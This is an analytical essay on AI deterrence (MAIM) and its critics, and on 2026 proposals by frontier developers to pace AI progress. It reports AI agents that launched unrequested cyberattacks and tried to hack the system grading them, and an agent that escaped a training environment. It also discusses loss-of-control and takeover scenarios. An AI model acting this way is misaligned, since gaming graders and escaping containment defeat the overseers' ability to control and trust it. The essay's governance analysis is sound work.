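In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one great power tries to build superintelligence alone, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that each power will hold back because it expects this. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. They think MAIM already exists but that governments will have to maintain it. They say they are describing the standoff, not recommending attacks, much as analysts of nuclear deterrence did not recommend nuclear war.

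### Why a rival's project threatens survival

Suppose the Chinese government learns that an American project is close to superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of it, China is in as much danger as the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues think China's survival is still at risk if the Americans keep control, because superintelligence would speed up all later military research. That research might produce a missile defence, or a way of finding submarines, that made China's nuclear weapons useless. China therefore has a reason to act whether or not it trusts American engineers to keep control.

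A rival state does have to believe that the American lead would be large. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that it could be, because of an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. The paper describes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a six-month lead could become worth five years. The paper also argues that a full-speed recursion would probably end in loss of control, given how limited present safeguards are.

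*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses similar premises to argue against a US race to superintelligence. People who favor such a race usually assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states are rational and put survival first. The paper argues that, under these assumptions, a race makes both war between great powers and loss of control more likely.

Fear of disaster may not be enough to restrain a state that also fears losing. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could come to accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. By contrast, before the first atomic test the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

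The inequality from the first section can show how sabotage might help here. In that example, a developer who feared the disaster held back because going ahead was worth −12 and holding back was worth 0. Now suppose that the developer is a state that values domination by a rival at −50, and that holding back leaves a 30% chance of domination while going ahead removes it. Holding back is now worth −15, so the state races. If it could count on sabotaging the rival, and this cut the chance of domination below 24%, it would again do better to hold back. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how MAIM offers a state protection as well as threatening it, and how a frightened state without that protection is in the same position as the fatalist.

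This is also why *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium. It argues that armed forces want exactly the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and that without a threat of force each side would expect the other to continue in secret.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Most of the stabilising measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* aim to stop an act of sabotage from turning into a war. Governments would agree on how to interpret an escalation ladder that runs from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattack, physical strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities. If both sides know the steps, neither should mistake a limited act for the start of a wider conflict. Governments would also build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

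Transparency would let a government distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. The paper suggests inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a developer's code and report only whether it complies, without revealing trade secrets. It also suggests that states agree not to put AI projects beyond the reach of sabotage. The precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Burying a data centre would be hard anyway, since the paper estimates that it would take three to five times as long to build.

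The lower steps of the ladder are mostly deterrence by denial, and the top step, which includes threats to things unrelated to AI, is deterrence by punishment. The authors do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will give states time and a motive to set up verification, after which several countries could supervise a slow recursion together.

### The actors MAIM leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues state that MAIM works only if dangerous AI capabilities are "restricted to rational actors". Deterrence is supposed to affect what great powers intend to do. For everyone else, they rely on the second part of their strategy, nonproliferation, which is supposed to limit what "rogue actors" can do. By rogue actors they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they consider less predictable.

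Nonproliferation has three parts. Governments would track advanced AI chips through export licences and inspections, and some chips could report their own location or shut down if smuggled. Developers would protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, against well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees. They would also build safeguards into the models they offer to the public. On this view, rivals would cooperate on nonproliferation, as Washington and Moscow did in keeping nuclear material away from terrorists.

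Denying chips is a good answer to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, because denial works without anyone knowing what the group fears. But the strategy treats an actor's size as nearly equivalent to whether others can deter it. Neither half of the strategy covers a large actor that others cannot deter. Such an actor already has the chips lawfully, so export controls do not affect it, and it does not fear sabotage.

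*Superintelligence Strategy* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton saying that "we should not resist succession" to AI. It discusses such views as a security problem, because an employee who held them might release model weights. Its remedies include background checks and limits on who can reach the weights. Those could stop an employee, but a founder with the same views decides who has access and would not need to steal the weights.

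The strategy partly answers this, because the founder is subject to a government. If Washington fears Chinese sabotage, it has a reason to restrain an American company whatever the founder thinks about extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, notes that MAIM includes limits on domestic AI development. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also warns that a government may let its companies press on for fear that interfering would lose the race. The division therefore assumes that anyone beyond deterrence is either small or controlled by a government that others can deter. Most frontier developers probably meet that condition in principle, since they are companies subject to national law, but it is much less certain that their governments would recognise the danger and act in time.

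A great power whose own leaders accepted catastrophe would be a harder case. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, consider a rival that pursues superintelligence "at all costs". They argue that other states could still make the riskiest methods less attractive and force the rival to spend money on protection instead of research. If it kept going, everyone would know its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Those steps would presumably be military, which is what Schelling called brute force rather than deterrence, and the target might have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state expecting such a response would go ahead, a judgement about leaders much like Waltz's.

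### Red lines

Critics of MAIM have mostly argued that it would fail even between rational governments. The researchers Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable. They find that MAIM lacks four of these, including clear red lines and attacks that everyone can see coming, and that the other three are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard because it threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to interrupt a project beforehand. They argue that it therefore does not matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur or whether anyone could hit back after a first strike. This reply makes some of the seven features irrelevant, but MAIM still needs clear red lines and visibility at least as much as nuclear deterrence does.

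Unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single event, AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China should treat as intolerable. A developer could keep each advance too small to justify a crisis. MIRI thinks even the obvious red line, fully automated AI research, would come too late, because a decisive advantage might follow soon after. An earlier line is hard to draw because a model trained to write better software also becomes more useful for AI research. Developers also often cannot predict how capable a model will be, and it can improve after training as people find better ways to use it.

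Hendrycks and Khoja defend automated research as a red line because most projections leave months or years between it and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. If talks don't make the line clear, an early, mild act of sabotage can show where it is.

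The reply works better against a rival who wants to stay well away from the line than against one who wants to get as close to it as possible. Advancing in small steps takes patience and a good sense of what the other side will tolerate, so a rational opponent is the most likely to do it.

### Seeing inside a rival's project

Deterrence also requires rival states to notice when a developer crosses the line. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state might hide its data centres or spread training across many sites, and that even an open project's military value may be hard to judge from abroad. The proposed remedy is inspections, which states are supposed to secure by threatening sabotage. MIRI argues that this is circular, because a state that cannot tell when to carry out its threat has little leverage to demand inspections until it already has them.

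According to Hendrycks and Khoja, poor visibility would push frightened states towards early attacks in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect the first information to come from spying, since intelligence agencies already have orders to watch rivals' technology, and security at most AI companies was "remarkably lax" when they wrote. Formal inspection would come later. Starting with spying breaks the circle, but only if companies stay easy to spy on. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that consequence, arguing that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take years, drive away foreign researchers and raise the risk of escalation.

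A rival that can watch a project may also be able to steal its model. Wildeford and Delaney see this as a reason no state may get far enough ahead to dominate the others. Theft could therefore reduce the motive for war, but it could also increase the number of governments that hold a dangerous model.

This objection also holds if everyone is rational, because the better a government reasons, the more clearly it will see the value of concealment.

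### Whether sabotage would stop anything

MIRI argues that sabotage would usually delay a project without ending it, because developers keep earlier copies of a model and can restart from one of them. It compares this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant but probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but MIRI reports no game in which sabotage halted development. Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, adds in the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

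In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an earlier RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) identify an even more basic problem, which is that a state loses its project whether it halts the project itself or others sabotage it. If the two losses are the same, the state may as well continue the project.

The same result held in the first section for leaders who cared about neither the disaster nor any sanction, but here the state may care about everything a normal government cares about. It only has to think that the race is worth running and that failing would leave it no worse off than abstaining, which amounts to setting S, the loss from being stopped, at 0.

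In practice S is not 0. Hendrycks and Khoja mention the expense of protecting a project and the research it displaces, and a state that fails could fall behind rivals who spent their money better. They add that MAIM would be useful even if it only slowed a determined state or moved it to safer methods. Their strongest evidence that sabotage would work is that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily, and that other states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

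MIRI accepts that a cautious government might give up if it expected to lose a huge investment, but doubts that the prospect of delay would deter a state choosing between world dominance and subjugation. States would then have to threaten things other than AI projects, which moves MAIM from deterrence by denial towards deterrence by punishment and makes war more likely. MIRI would instead draw the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where outsiders can see more and disruption would set the developer back further.

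### Escalation

States can deter sabotage as they deter other attacks. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Chinese leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk such a response. In Zagare's terms, their threat to sabotage could be capable but not credible, because they would not want to carry it out. The United States could encourage this restraint by promising massive retaliation and hiding its projects, and Wildeford and Delaney do not think such a strategy is obviously riskier than a MAIM regime that lacks clear rules.

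Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM requires each side to stay ready to strike first. Mazarr quotes the earlier RAND commentary's warning that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government watching the other's research for a moment of danger that nobody can define.

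Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the attempt to build superintelligence unilaterally. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence, and they expect international norms to reflect this as officials come to understand the stakes. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison looks less encouraging now that the bombing has left Iran closed to inspectors and more openly interested in a bomb. Sabotaging an AI project could likewise leave outsiders with less information and make the target more determined to finish.

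Fear of escalation mainly affects rational governments. A reckless government would be more willing to carry out its threats, which would make those threats more credible and war more likely.

### Leaders who misjudge

The remaining objection concerns what leaders believe. China might not realise how close an American project was, or it might realise and issue warnings that Washington took for a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney add that an American president could reject a sensible settlement because it looked like giving in to blackmail. This objection depends on bad judgement more than the others do, though a government can misread evidence without having strange goals. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American security analysts already understand the stakes and that it would be unwise to assume their Chinese counterparts do not. That is plausible for analysts, but a head of government might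 not act on their advice.

Mazarr, writing in 2026, reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no moment of defeat approaching. Mazarr largely agrees, and expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, with years between some discoveries and their military use. If so, rival states may never see a reason to launch the attack that MAIM predicts, and the threat of it will not restrain anyone.

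*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines three ways in which the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) might lead to preventive war. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and a preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from growing stronger. Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, and thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. MAIM relies mainly on states that are behind attacking to prevent a rival's monopoly, so this finding suggests that the deterrent is weaker and that there is a different danger of attack by the state in front.

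The size of either danger also depends on what people believe about AI. In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, takes the RAND work to mean that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark sees a problem here for anyone who advises governments, because explaining the stakes could raise the risk of attack. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report a similar result from an exercise they ran at RAND. Participants who thought that the first state to get AGI would have a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the US government's usual procedures. MAIM works only if leaders are alarmed enough to make credible threats and calm enough to follow an escalation ladder, and those procedures help keep them calm.

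*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, estimates the probability of each step in the argument. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM works roughly as predicted. The same figures imply a chance of about 17% that China does serious damage and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's judgements, but Delaney is fairly sympathetic to MAIM and still rates the dangerous outcome as not much less likely than the intended one.

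### Reassuring a rival who might strike first

A leading state could also try to make rivals less afraid. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states, which they call "trampling". They note that Hendrycks and Khoja, who say states cannot trust each other on this point, do not consider whether a state could deliberately build trust.

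A promise by the United States has two problems. The country would be making it before it had overwhelming power, and a penalty that matters today might be trivial afterwards. Its intentions could also change if new people took office or if dominance became achievable.

A game in the appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* shows what a promise would have to do. State A, which is heading for a decisive advantage, is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. It sends a signal, and State B then decides whether to start a preventive war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side loses 10 in a war, B loses 50 if A tramples it, and an aggressive A gains 100 by trampling B. B attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above one in five, since a one-in-five chance of losing 50 is as bad as a certain loss of 10.

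A cannot prove its good faith to B just by spending money, because an aggressive A gains even more from avoiding the war and would spend it too. A public promise changes an aggressive A's behaviour only if A would lose at least 100 by breaking it, which is far more than the loss of reputation that usually backs a diplomatic promise.

The paper therefore also considers stronger commitments. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in another country that could seize or destroy them if it broke its word, or build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks. It could also train AI systems to refuse to help with trampling. Rivals would have to verify that these measures were real and that no secret systems existed, and the methods for verifying this are immature.

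The outlook is better if B is unsure, as a real government would be. Suppose B sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will get one if it is, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. The combined chance is one in eight, already below the point at which B attacks, and modest reassurance could keep it there.

All of this assumes a rival that dislikes war, compares it with the alternative and revises its beliefs on new evidence, as B does in the formal game using Bayes' rule. If B lost only 1 from war instead of 10, it would attack whenever the chance of trampling exceeded 2%. If B welcomed war, it would attack whatever A did. Reassurance can keep a government from striking out of fear, but it gives a reckless developer no reason to stop.

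Two other RAND proposals share that limit. Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and protect its data centres. This is close to the opposite of what MAIM requires. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience and state that their strategy does not restrict the pace of progress. Both proposals might make war less likely while leaving developers free to continue.

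Restraint of this kind also addresses only one of the two fears behind MAIM. It could persuade China that the United States would not misuse a superintelligence under American control, but not that the Americans could keep control of it. If the Chinese government doubted that they could, it would still have a reason to sabotage the project, even if it fully trusted American intentions.

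## The view that leading developers can hold back together

Between July and November 2026, the leaders of several frontier developers publicly called for limits on their own industry. They want rivals to hold back by agreement, without the threats of sabotage that MAIM depends on.

### Five proposals in five months

Employees made the first proposal. On 28 July more than 1,200 people at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance ..." for controlling the pace of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,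 and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They turned to the government because no single company could risk stopping alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped with the wording, so staff were not acting against management.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development immediately. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more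 capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The plan in that essay has three steps. First, every frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, so that they could verify its promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants developers to take enough time to make each model safe, but not to halt training, and thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

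On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord asks for four layers of oversight: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them. The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

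Two more proposals appeared on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced AI in general. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, instead propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

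| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | What would happen to a holdout | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Nothing | Fear of the catastrophe |
| Amodei's September plan | The rate of progress | Evaluators inside each company | Nothing, unless governments made the steps compulsory | Fear of the catastrophe |
| White House Accord | No capability, only how companies oversee their models | Staff, board and an outside auditor | Nothing beyond criticism | Fear of the catastrophe and of a bad reputation |
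| Amodei's November plan | How soon a new model may work on its successor, and the general pace | Embedded evaluators and auditors | It would be breaking the law | Fear of a sanction |
| OpenAI's plan | How capable AI becomes relative to people | Nobody named | Not stated | Fear of the catastrophe |

Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. As a promise not to accept catastrophe, this is weak, because anyone who counts the disaster as a loss of any size can make it honestly. That includes an optimist, and also the developer in the first section who thought the disaster three times as bad as the prize was good and still went ahead. Only someone who does not mind the disaster would have to lie to make the promise, and they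 could do so.

### Agreeing on a number

A shared limit on capability needs a measurement that rivals accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI uses the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. At about 0.76, models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these losses are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.1.

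Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He would like developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until people can monitor AI behaviour better than they can now by reading the reasoning that models write out.

The researcher David Manheim, who quotes this passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), objects that OpenAI and Anthropic cut text into tokens differently. Suppose that two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 99. If one company's software cuts the text into, say, 100 tokens and the other's cuts it into 130, the losses per token are 0.99 and 0.76. The second model would appear to have made all the progress from GPT-3.5 to research mathematics without predicting anything better. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead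 would remove this difference. But Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that each company also tests its models on its own private code, so the companies would need a common test that none of them could train on.

Kaplan's other objection is harder to meet. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text. Developers then improve the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scored 142.5. A cap on pretraining alone would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the plan could account for gains from reinforcement learning, but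 rivals could dispute each added measurement.

Supporters of MAIM have similar trouble drawing a red line. A mistake about a voluntary limit is less dangerous because a disputed score wouldn't lead to the bombing of a data centre. But if each company scores itself, the one that most wants to continue will be tempted to interpret its score generously, and an optimist may do so in good faith. The Rupture Brief observes that neither OpenAI essay includes outside checks, whereas Kaplan suggests evaluators inside the companies.

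### From example to law

Anthropic's strategy has relied heavily on setting an example, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

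The pressure here is a mild sanction, the loss of staff and customers. Unlike most of the other voluntary measures, it can therefore influence a developer who accepts catastrophe but still wants to hire good engineers. It would have much less effect on a developer whose staff and investors shared its views, or on one that already had enough engineers.

Amodei's November essay puts more weight on law. A company can ignore an example, but a law with auditors and penalties would apply to the head of the fifth firm as well as to the four who are afraid. The plan would then require only that most developers obey the law and that somebody catches the rest, not that every developer fears the catastrophe. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei also wants any federal law to serve mainly as a minimum standard that states could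 exceed in most areas.

American law does not bind China, and Amodei has changed his position less on foreign rivals than on American ones. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, described advanced AI as a rite of passage for humanity. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, a French introduction to the September essay, recalls that in January Amodei thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, took Amodei to be affirming a commitment to racing.

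That was close to the fatalist's reasoning, though Amodei has never been a fatalist about AI as a whole. In November he argued that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers work, and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. In January he doubted that slowing down would change the odds. He now thinks it would, and that today's models, unlike those of 2023, give researchers something useful to study in the extra time.

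However, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. His plan is therefore to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to control exports to it. Coordination depends on Chinese leaders fearing the shared catastrophe, while export controls make it physically harder for Chinese developers to catch up, whatever their leaders fear. By lengthening the American lead, the controls also give American companies some room to slow down without losing it.

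The two policies also interfere with each other. Chinese leaders may see an offer to slow down together as an attempt to preserve an American lead that the export controls helped create. A Chinese leader could fear an AI disaster as much as Amodei does and still refuse, for the same reason that a rival in the last section might fear even a perfectly controlled American superintelligence.

In a footnote, Amodei applauds the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But in early October, soon after a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Trump would have to take the global step in Amodei's plan, and for now he does not support it.

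### What the companies have given up

Companies can talk about slowing down without giving anything up, so delays and pauses are better evidence of what they will accept. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of a closed training environment. Altman and Brockman say this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work (its efforts to make the model behave as intended), and that no security incident prompted the decision. Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

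Neither company made its delay depend on what rivals did, and no inspector or court was involved, so fear of an accident can evidently restrain a developer for some weeks. Security also has commercial value, because stolen weights would help competitors, so Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence of concern for humanity than a pause without that benefit would be.

Anthropic has also adopted a shorter version of the speed limit it proposed. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If rivals are only a few months apart, a company that waited 90 days alone might lose most or all of its lead, but it would lose much less by waiting 14. The difference between the two waiting periods gives a rough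 idea of how much restraint Anthropic will exercise without a guarantee that others must do the same. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors were not alarmed.

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman raised the possibility of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September. Companies were still releasing models rapidly at the time, including OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause in training can free chips for paying customers, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a pause is due to caution.

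This is not necessarily hypocrisy, because neither company promised to stop releasing models. Altman and Brockman write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and Amodei says that progress will still seem fast under his plan. Puel calls Anthropic's September commitment the first time a developer had promised unilateral measures without coordination, but also calls the measures modest. That assessment seems fair, and the November delay only partly changes it. The companies have shown that they will accept a delay of weeks, but not yet whether any of them would accept a delay of a year or abandon a model that looked profitable and probably safe.

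### Whose interests the limits serve

Critics have long suspected Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means influencing rules to favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of pursuing it by spreading fear. He said this almost a year before the pacing essays, but the charge applies reasonably well to them, since audits and mandatory waits cost a rich company relatively little and may keep smaller ones out. Amodei mentions such accusations and replies that Anthropic has advocated regulation despite them, which is better evidence of the company's persistence than of its motives.

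A speed limit tends to protect the leading developer's advantage, while a ceiling on capability works against it. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If both must wait 90 days before using each new model for research, the leader stays three months ahead. If both must stop at the same level of capability, the leader stops first and the follower catches up. Anthropic emphasises a speed limit and OpenAI a ceiling, which a suspicious reader might connect with a remark by Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race. But a rule that benefits the company proposing it can still reduce the danger for everyone, and a ceiling that nobody enforces would not hold the leader back much.

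Karpf's own objection is about who should be in charge. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he does not want the AI industry to regulate itself, least of all guided by a company that was then preparing to go public. Even a sincere chief executive faces pressure from investors, and may have successors who are less worried.

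Karpf's point counts most against the White House Accord, which leaves companies to organise their own oversight, including hiring the auditor. It counts less against Amodei's November plan, in which he asks for legislation and so accepts much of the point. Embedded evaluators fall between the two. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but unlike a bank, an AI company that has invited its evaluators can presumably send them away unless the law prevents it.

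### Who goes first

Even a sincere company may lose by slowing down if its rivals do not. Altman and Brockman say shared rules are needed so that cautious developers do not fall behind. Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. Siddiqui thought OpenAI might struggle to reach a consensus with its competitors.

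In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies to the blogger Scott Alexander's version of this objection. Irving thinks Alexander was attacking an unusually weak plan, in which a company simply stops. In a better plan, the company stops work on more capable models, moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if nobody else follows.

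The fatalist from the first section shows why the condition matters. For this developer, going ahead was worth −12 and holding back alone was worth −20. Suppose that a pause which rivals joined would be worth −5, because it would cut the chance of disaster to 5%. An unconditional pause is then worth trying only if the chance that rivals join is above about 53%. If the company can resume when rivals don't join, losing only 1 from the delay, that threshold falls to 12.5%. These numbers are invented too, but they show that a company that can change its mind needs much less confidence that its rivals will join.

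The condition also makes the decision harder. Irving observes that a company would have to commit to acting on ambiguous evidence about how others had responded, which companies rarely do. A rival might announce a pause but keep a small team working, or slow down for unrelated reasons. Embedded evaluators could help by giving each company information about the others that it would not believe from a press release.

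A conditional pause, however, gives a developer who accepts catastrophe no incentive to stop. With the same prize, going ahead is worth +8 to that developer, while pausing is worth 0 if everyone joins and 7 if nobody joins and it resumes. The optimist is in nearly the same position. Neither would start or join a pause voluntarily, and every company that did join would leave them with fewer competitors for the prize. The fearful companies might then resume as well, so one visible holdout could end a pause that every participant wanted.

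### A punishment from the AI itself

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), Manheim suggests a way to make defection less attractive without inspectors or new institutions. He proposes a widely endorsed public statement that anyone who breaks an agreement on superintelligence should lose more than they gained by breaking it. The statement would be addressed partly to the superintelligence itself. If that system understood and shared ordinary human ideas of fairness, it could punish the people who cheated to build it, or refuse to reward them. Developers would know this in advance, and they would find it hard to keep the norm out of the system's training data if enough people endorsed it.

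Under this proposal, a developer can lose even if it evades every human authority and its AI works. The penalty has to exceed the prize. Suppose a developer accepts catastrophe and values success at 10. If the AI might only take the prize away, trying is worthwhile unless that outcome is certain. If the AI would instead impose a loss of 30, a chance of more than one in four is enough to deter the developer. The proposal could therefore deter some developers who are indifferent to human extinction but care about their own wealth and freedom.

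Whether the threat is credible to a developer depends on what the developer believes about an AI that does not exist yet. A developer who expects to build an AI that obeys its owner and ignores broader norms has no reason to worry. Manheim argues that such a system would be untrustworthy, so building it would be disastrous for its creators too. But a developer confident enough to build it would probably trust it because it was obedient. Likewise, a government that had never accepted the agreement might expect that an AI trained on its own view of history would approve of the government's actions.

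Optimists may not see themselves as defectors, since they think the model they are training is safe and falls below the limit. Successionists may be motivated by the prospect of the AI existing and taking over from humanity rather than by money, so some might willingly accept the AI stripping them of their money afterwards. The threat also adds no deterrent if the developer loses control and the AI cares about neither the agreement nor its makers, because anyone prepared to accept that outcome before Manheim's statement would be equally prepared to accept it afterwards.

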